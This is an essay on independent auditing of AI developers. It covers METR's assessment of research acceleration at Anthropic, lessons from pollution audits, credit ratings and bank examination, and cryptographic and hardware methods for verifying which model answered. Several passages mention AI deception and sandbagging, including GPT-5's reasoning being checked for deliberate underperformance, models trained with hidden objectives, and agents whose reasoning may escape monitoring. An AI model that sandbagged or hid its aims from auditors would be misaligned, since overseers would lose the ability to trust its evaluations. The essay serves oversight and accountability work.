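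METR (2026) had already raised this problem in May, when it described a survey of its own and warned that people have difficulty answering complicated quantitative questions accurately. That same month, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. It objected to the staff survey's sample size and wording, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses similar doubts about an earlier figure. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings, and the essay considers this very unlikely.

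Measuring output may be a better guide than asking for opinions, but it also requires assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under every economic model he tried, this increase implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line of code was worth as much as before, an assumption that fails if AI writes longer or worse code. He also noted that some of his colleagues disagreed, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

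### Do METR and Anthropic disagree?

METR published a second document alongside the assessment, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before a catastrophe becomes likely.

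The two reports seem to conflict partly because they cover different periods. Anthropic's August report covers the period up to July, while METR's "around twice" describes Anthropic in October, after it had trained Models 3 and 4. If research was accelerating throughout, Anthropic's "not yet" could have been correct in July but out of date by October. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed what she called the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

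Whether research is "twice" as fast also depends on whether the comparison is with the pace before October 2025 or the pace without AI. Suppose that research now goes at 2.0 times its earlier pace and that AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes research 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7 times, as fast, which is below the threshold of two. But researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. If that help had made them 20% faster, removing it as well would lower the pace without AI to about 1.03 and raise the ratio to about 1.9. If research now went at 3 times its earlier pace, with the same 80% share from AI, the ratio would be above two even without this correction. METR's headline figure therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic crossed the threshold, and "plausible" seems the right word.

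These differences don't fully explain the disagreement, because METR reviewed the same July models that Anthropic's report covered and had read the report's private version. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

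METR's view on the threshold was close to what Anthropic had written privately. The larger gap was between Anthropic's private and public versions. The public statement was defensible as a best estimate, but it didn't say how close the estimate was to the threshold or how easily it could be wrong. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." An outside critic with only the public version could not have discovered this.

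### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions."

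The removed material included the detailed description of what data METR had received, which METR replaced with a summary. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR says it saw no evidence of any bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

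METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It acknowledged that the report was not transparent about the evidence and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team did not fully agree, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same records.

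McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information. He said it could also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

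This is a good argument for hiding a training method that a competitor could copy. It is a weaker argument for hiding a number that only measures how fast Anthropic is progressing, and KSL reports that the redactions also limited how much detail METR could give in its estimates of the acceleration. Of McCandlish's two reasons, danger to the public may justify keeping something from everyone, but a commercial secret could perhaps be shared with a reviewer who doesn't work for a competitor. If METR could mark each redaction with the reason for it, readers would at least know how much of the missing evidence was withheld for each reason.

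Anthropic's interests conflicted, so it isn't obvious which way the redactions would bias the published account. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like hearing that its research is accelerating. But in September, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, which made rapid acceleration awkward to report. Anthropic did let METR publish a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's own public one.

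### The review that lost nothing

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under much stricter terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic had made a good case that its models were unlikely to cause serious harm by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers state that Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and that they made only minor changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the review as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

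| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's argument about misalignment | The acceleration of Anthropic's research |
| Evidence | The internal risk report only | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report |
| Publication veto | Yes | None reported |
| Redaction right | Any part | Any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

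The number of redactions is a poor measure of an audit's quality. The October review lacks them, but the reviewers call it relatively lightweight, and they worked entirely from an argument that Anthropic had written, so they had little chance of finding a fact that Anthropic had left out. They also had few secrets to reveal, which probably explains the lack of redactions better than generosity on Anthropic's part. A company's veto can also influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it.

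A report with no redactions can still rely on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, notes that Anthropic had not asked for comment on specific redactions but had relied heavily on private tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether omitting that material was appropriate. Readers could at least see the November redactions and knew that they mattered.

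### Who could repeat the work?

Outsiders can test Anthropic's public models, estimate how fast those have improved, and check METR's reasoning about the published scores. Brinsa's doubts about the confidence interval, the earlier baseline and the staff polls mostly come from METR's own caveats, and an outside critic would struggle to go much further. Mowshowitz found the estimate unsurprising and wished that Anthropic had redacted less. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The evidence changed their minds, which counts somewhat in the finding's favour but doesn't let anyone else examine that evidence.

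If Anthropic later releases Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders could run them on public benchmarks and see whether the scores fit METR's trend. This would test the 1.9 figure, but it would come late and provide little evidence about AI's 80% share. A rival could compare the result with its own experience of using AI for research, but it couldn't see Anthropic's figures. A second auditor with METR's access could check both numbers, especially if it chose its own statistical assumptions before seeing METR's. Mowshowitz would also like Congress to subpoena the full report.

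McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the R&D threshold. Readers could then compare two interpretations of the same private records. The comparison would be a check only if Anthropic also published some of the scores and compute figures it removed from METR's report, or explained how it estimates how fast its research would go without AI.

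## Can auditors be independent of the companies they examine?

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic had to take much of it on trust. How much they should trust an auditor depends partly on who chose it, who pays it, and what it would lose by displeasing the company. The best experiment on these questions took place in Indian factories.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper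 audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
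- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers ran repeat checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat checks found that only 41% did. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) at 73% of the plants, while the repeat checks found such readings at 19%. The auditors had apparently invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

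Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Merton explained the honesty of scientists in the same way.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved, although the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends on a few very dirty plants, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Plants had good reason to fear an honest report because the regulator had ordered about 10% of them cut off from utilities such as electricity in the year before the study.

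The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some repeat checks. Without repeat checks, a plant could quietly pay its assigned auditor for a better report. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015.

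### Why more auditors can make things worse

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business for decades, and legislators and regulators often called for more competition. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting defaults. Fitch did not expand at random, so other changes in the market could explain part of this, and the evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

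Competition normally improves a product because customers want quality, but companies that pay for their own credit ratings want high ones. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency had more business at stake, as one would expect if it was trying to please its customers. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since borrowers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. Investors in an AI company, and customers who have built their business on its model, may similarly want a favorable audit.

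Letting the borrower choose which rating to publish can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's estimate contains a random error, and the borrower publishes only the most favourable estimate. With two agencies, the published rating will on average be too high by 0.56 standard deviations of that error, and with three by 0.85.

Competition can also make honesty less profitable. In an earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (2009), Becker and Milbourn argued that rating agencies maintain the quality of their ratings partly to protect their reputations. Suppose an inflated rating earns an agency $3 million now but has a 40% chance of destroying its future profits. If those profits are worth $10 million, the expected loss is $4 million, so inflating the rating doesn't pay. If a new competitor reduces their value to $6 million, the expected loss falls to $2.4 million,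 and inflating the rating becomes profitable.

Adding AI auditors would therefore do little for independence, and might reduce it, if developers still chose among them. Reuters reports that experts are concerned about this because Anthropic and OpenAI both pick their own evaluators.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR with resident bank examiners on the grounds that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The examiners' record is mixed, even though a bank can't remove them, which might be expected to make them much tougher than an invited evaluator like METR.

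In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He reported that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks and that its staff were reluctant to speak up when they disagreed.

Beim relied on interviews, but a 2014 study by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used something closer to an experiment. Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so the economists could compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The state examiners' leniency seemed to come partly from concern about the local economy, and the economists found no evidence that it came from hopes of a job at a bank.

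Public officials who examine companies also have a conflict of interest when those companies can take their fees to another regulator, as some banks could. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status to move to a different federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office depended on fees from the lenders it supervised and had courted Countrywide. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself, and Congress later abolished the office.

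METR has less power than a bank examiner, but it can publish its findings. American examiners must keep their ratings of banks confidential, so outsiders rarely learn that an examiner has become too lenient until a bank fails. METR's readers can compare its reports with later events and complain if the reports seem too favorable, although redactions make this harder.

Long contact with a company may change how auditors see it, even if nobody threatens them. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are encouraging because better incentives did change what auditors reported. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while METR's staff have desks at Anthropic.

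Banking supervisors sometimes rotate examiners between banks to limit such attachments. Rotation would be harder for METR because a replacement would start with little knowledge of the embedded team's work. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see that work. This separation also makes it harder for METR's other staff to notice if the six have become too close to Anthropic.

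In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas six people could spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. This is his opinion, based on his experience of security audits, and METR can use AI to read faster. But an overworked auditor has to decide what to skip, and may well ask the company's employees what matters.

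### Who pays METR and Accenture?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard for independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR meets the financial part of this standard better than most. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it relies on donations, with commitments of about $71 million reported in August 2026. But it has accepted free access to developers' models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An investor in Anthropic could want an auditor to go easy on the company even if the company paid the auditor nothing.

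METR's published work is evidence that ties to a company don't always stop an auditor from criticising it. METR found fault with Anthropic's February risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. In November METR criticised the next report too. Such ties could still have subtler effects, such as influencing which questions METR thinks are worth asking, and those effects wouldn't be visible in its published reports.

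Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting company Accenture. Under a deal of 18 September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. ChannelNews' *Anthropic et Accenture vont investir 2 milliards de dollars* reports that Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March, gaining more than 400 AI specialists, and that Faculty had already worked for several large AI developers.

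Accenture's ownership of Faculty may create a bigger conflict of interest than the fee. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses adopt AI. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product its parent company relies on.

On the day of the deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter saying that independent evaluators should not belong to AI companies or be governed by them, have "other significant commercial business with them", or accept payment that depends on what they find. Accenture seems not to meet the condition about other commercial business.

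The letter doesn't rule out a flat fee from the developer. The evidence from Gujarat suggests this may be too lenient, because an auditor who expects to lose the next contract after a harsh report is in effect paid for a kind one. A flat fee solves this only if someone other than the developer decides whether to rehire the auditor.

Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's evaluation work, whereas a small consultancy with one major client might not be. Its contract is also non-exclusive, and it plans to evaluate other developers. Anthropic has been frank about the problem. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, it thinks pooled or government sources should eventually pay for evaluation, and until then it plans to try different arrangements with different evaluators.

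### An auditor's need for access

An auditor that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to see its proprietary evidence. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR would keep its donations but lose the evidence it needs for its most important work. This looks like operational dependence by Anthropic's own definition, and any embedded evaluator would be dependent in the same way.

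Donors may also judge METR partly by the access it gets, so losing access could reduce its funding even though no developer pays it. This pressure is hard to observe, but METR and Redwood admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack.

A longer guarantee of access would help auditors stay independent, because an auditor who could lose access next month has reason to be careful about criticizing the developer. If the developer guaranteed three years of access and could end it early only for a proven security breach, the auditor could publish a harsh report in the first year and still have access to check the developer's response.

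People also move between developers and auditors. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Such people know how developers train their models and where they keep the records, which outsiders struggle to learn. But they may be examining former colleagues, or hoping for a job at a company that pays far more than a charity. The study of American bank examiners is mildly reassuring about this, but AI developers may offer larger rewards, and very few people have the necessary skills. A rule that made auditors wait two years before joining a developer would reduce the temptation, but it might also deter good researchers from becoming auditors.

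The sector is tiny, which makes each of these problems worse. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood, took part in OpenAI's pilot, and now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR tends to miss a kind of problem, several assessments that look separate may all miss it. But the shortage of auditors also makes each one's reputation valuable to developers, which gives METR some bargaining power. A developer that expelled it after a critical report would have trouble finding a replacement with equal credibility.

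### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor inside a company learns much from employees, so its independence depends partly on whether they feel free to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

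Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang said others had left OpenAI under suspicious circumstances before. In a joint letter to the company's safety leadership, the three warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

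OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It said it generally keeps employment matters private, and it promised to continue working with outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, though OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

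Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence it says it has, and the researchers say they never received a specific accusation. Both sides could be partly right, for instance if a researcher broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less critical. One of the researchers' fears did not come true, as OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, but the terms were narrower than METR had wanted.

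The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to auditors even if they were justified. If an engineer knows that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact over his communication with METR, but doesn't know what he did wrong, the safest course is to tell an auditor as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear without publishing confidential details by letting someone whom both sides trust read the investigation file and say whether it supports the dismissals. It could also write down what employees may tell an auditor and promise not to dismiss anyone for staying within those limits.

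### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations (METR) | The developer | Donors | The auditor needs the developer's consent |
| Direct payment (Accenture) | The developer | The developer | The auditor wants to keep its client |
| Pooled funding | The fund's board | All participating developers | Developers may all want a lenient auditor |
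| Random assignment | A draw | The developer or a pool | A developer could still reward the auditor privately |
| Public funding | A government | Taxpayers | The government may want its own AI industry to succeed |
| Insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer cares only about harm it would have to pay for |

If developers paid auditors through a shared fund, no single developer could punish an auditor by withholding its fee. But all developers want to avoid embarrassing findings about faults their models share, so a fund they controlled might hire lenient auditors for everyone. To prevent this, developers could make contributions fixed in advance and have no seats on the fund's board. Large developers would presumably resent paying the most and having no say.

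Random assignment is the most direct way to stop companies choosing their own auditors, but it requires many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and they all measured the same pollutants by the same methods. Few organisations, however, can judge whether a model's training rewarded deception. If only two were qualified, random assignment would still give the developer its preferred auditor half the time. The developer would also have to show its secrets to an auditor it hadn't chosen, and that auditor might examine a competitor next.

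Repeat checks look easier to adopt. A second team with the same access could recheck a random fifth of an auditor's findings, without the auditor knowing which fifth. This would work well for a test score or a search of training records, but less well for a claim that a model has no hidden aims, because both teams could use the same inadequate method and agree on the wrong answer. Paying auditors for accuracy has the same weakness, since someone has to know the right answer before they can reward it.

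One way round this is to test auditors with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A neutral body could give AI auditors a model with a hidden fault and publish who found it. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a hidden objective into a model, and three of four teams discovered it. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good result would not prove that an auditor can find everything, but the test would at least expose auditors who don't look.

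Governments could pay for audits or employ the auditors, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. Auditors would then not need to please a developer, but a government that sees its AI companies as a source of growth or military strength has its own reasons to be lenient, much as state bank examiners worried about their local economies. Public bodies would also struggle to match developers' salaries, and a new government might cut their budget or change their priorities.

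An insurer that must pay when a model causes harm has a strong reason to want an accurate audit, and it can charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are hardly any for the most serious AI risks. Policies also cap what the insurer pays. If the cap is $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the insurer covers only 1% of it. And because insurers compete for customers, a developer could shop for the one with the easiest audit. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, than to catastrophes.

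Most of these arrangements also need a way to stop developers from leaving. Gujarat's regulator could impose an auditor on a plant because the law already required an audit. An AI developer that disliked an auditor assigned by lot or chosen by the fund could withdraw from a voluntary scheme.

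## Can a claim be verified without revealing the secret behind it?

An auditor can read a developer's secrets only with the developer's permission, and the public has to take the auditor's word for what the secrets contain. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have developed ways to check certain facts about a secret without showing it to anyone. All of these methods still require some trust. For instance, a reader may have to trust a chip maker instead of the developer.

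### Hiding the questions

A held-out test set is a set of questions that the tester keeps secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. But the first test may reveal the questions, because an auditor who tests a model through its API sends every question to the developer's servers, which can record it. Even without the answer key, the developer's staff can work out the answers and train the next model on them.

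The auditor can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions and also check whether they leaked. Suppose the auditor writes 400 questions, uses a random 200 on this year's model and saves the rest. If next year's model scores 80% on the used questions and 60% on the unused ones, the used questions have probably leaked, because the random split makes the two halves about equally hard and the gap is more than four times the typical random error. The auditor gives up half of the questions each time.

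### Sealing a result in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix a statement now and reveal it later. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model in March but doesn't want competitors to know how good it is until September:

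1. It writes "Model M solved 61.3% of test T on 4 March" and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of this text and publishes only the hash.
3. In September it publishes the sentence and the random number.
4. Anyone can hash them again. If the result matches the hash from March, the developer had written that exact sentence by then.

The random number is necessary because there are only 1,001 possible scores from 0.0% to 100.0%. Without it, a competitor could hash all 1,001 versions of the sentence and see which one matched.

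A commitment doesn't make the sentence true, since the developer could have sealed a false score. A developer can also seal many statements and open only the one that suits it. Ten yes-or-no forecasts have 1,024 possible outcomes, so a developer that sealed a prediction for each could always open one that was entirely correct. If developers had to publish their hashes in a single numbered register, readers could count the ones that stayed closed. If a developer also sealed its plan for every test before running it, outsiders could see how many tests it had run, which they need to know to interpret the results it publishes.

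Commitments can also settle questions about who found something first. If Mario Rodríguez Mestre had published a hash of his draft before showing it to Claude, he could later have proved what his team knew about the enzyme system and when, without revealing it to competitors at the time.

### Testing a model on locked hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't normally read it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety tests in such hardware. In outline, an audit of this kind works as follows:

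1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program that both can inspect.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip computes its hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature, so each knows which program will receive its secret. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions.
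4. The program runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as a score.
5. The chip signs the score together with hashes of the program, the model and the questions.

Anyone can check the signature, even though the developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the model's weights. This also solves the main problem with held-out test sets.

*Attestable Audits* concedes that its method still depends on trusted hardware providers. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a post on a company blog, NVIDIA's own white paper on this feature of its H100 chip excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the guarantee. This matters for an audit because the developer may control the building where the chips are. A neutral data centre would reduce the risk, but the developer would have to send its most valuable file there. A signature also guarantees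 only that the agreed program ran, so using an enclave does not improve a weak test.

### Is the audited model the one on sale?

The signed result identifies the model the auditor tested, but customers can't see which model is answering them. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* points out that a developer could switch to a cheaper model to save money or to a more expensive one to inflate its test results. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) adds that a provider could compress the model heavily or send stored answers without users being able to tell. A developer worried about a safety test could direct the auditor to a more cautious version, which would be easy because auditors often use accounts the developer set up for them.

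The sources on these methods describe this as a possibility but don't report a developer caught doing it to an auditor. In the closest known case, Meta promoted scores from a version it had not given developers. A mismatch can also be innocent, such as when the company updates the product a week after the audit.

An auditor can run an inexpensive check by asking the same questions from its own account and from an ordinary customer's. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to one question 70% of the time and the substitute answers "yes" 60% of the time. With about 350 answers to that question from each account, the auditor would have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. But filters or hidden instructions could also cause a difference, and a developer that recognised the customer account as the auditor's could switch models there too.

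In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) with each answer. A checker runs the same text through a copy of the claimed model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This can reveal that the model was changed, but the checker needs a copy of the weights. If the model is secret, the checker must therefore be someone the developer trusts.

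### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a copy. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines it as a way to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond the proof itself. Here the statement is "the model with this fingerprint produced this answer to this question".

A checker can test the result of a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose someone claims that grid A times grid B equals grid C, where each grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. Picking a random column of numbers, r, and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r takes only three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided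 the checker picks r from a large enough range. Proof systems for AI models apply more elaborate checks of this kind to the whole calculation, and also disguise the numbers so that the checker doesn't learn the weights.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and at the cryptography company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, which is a commitment like the sealed test score, and can then attach a proof to each answer. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has released. The costs below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

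| Step | Cost in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| Making the fingerprint | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests |
| Making a proof | 70 to 95 times the graphics-processor time of ordinary processing |
| Sending a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds, without a graphics processor |

These proofs take a lot of computation, but producing them is much faster than before. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, so it would need about nine seconds for the same number.

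A provider could prove a random one in 1,000 of its answers instead of all of them, which would raise its computing bill by roughly 7% to 10%. It would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it had to prove. If it had used the wrong model for 1% of ten million answers, it would be unable to prove about 100 of the 10,000 selected. But if it cheated only on an auditor's 500 questions, there would be a 61% chance that none of them were selected, so auditors should demand proofs for a larger share of their own tests. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) apply sampling within a single answer. The provider commits to the calculation and reveals random parts of it, which takes far less computing than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee.

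FlashProve can't yet do this for a commercial chatbot. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a long conversation contains, and works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Its proofs also apply to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas commercial services normally use different arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number version's choice at every token. An honest provider would therefore have to change how it runs its model to prove its answers this way.

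The checker must also get the fingerprint from someone other than the provider. Otherwise, the provider could supply any fingerprint, and the proof would show only that some model gave the answer. An auditor could solve this by publishing the fingerprint of the model it tested.

Anthropic faces a further obstacle because FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic doesn't show Claude's architecture even to METR. UA.News reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system. Developers still have their own reason to want something like it, as *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that such proofs would help them detect insiders who tamper with a model while it is in use.

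### Asking the developer to confirm it

An auditor can ask the developer to confirm a fact in writing. METR did this in 2025 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. That conclusion would be much weaker if training had taught the model to write misleading reasoning. METR could not inspect the training, so it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

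The less likely OpenAI was to confirm something false, the more its confirmation should have raised confidence. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure of a fact, and the developer will certainly confirm it if it is true. If the developer would confirm a false statement only 10% of the time, its confirmation raises the auditor's confidence to about 99%. If it would do so half of the time, confidence rises only to about 95%, and if it would always do so, confidence stays at 90%.

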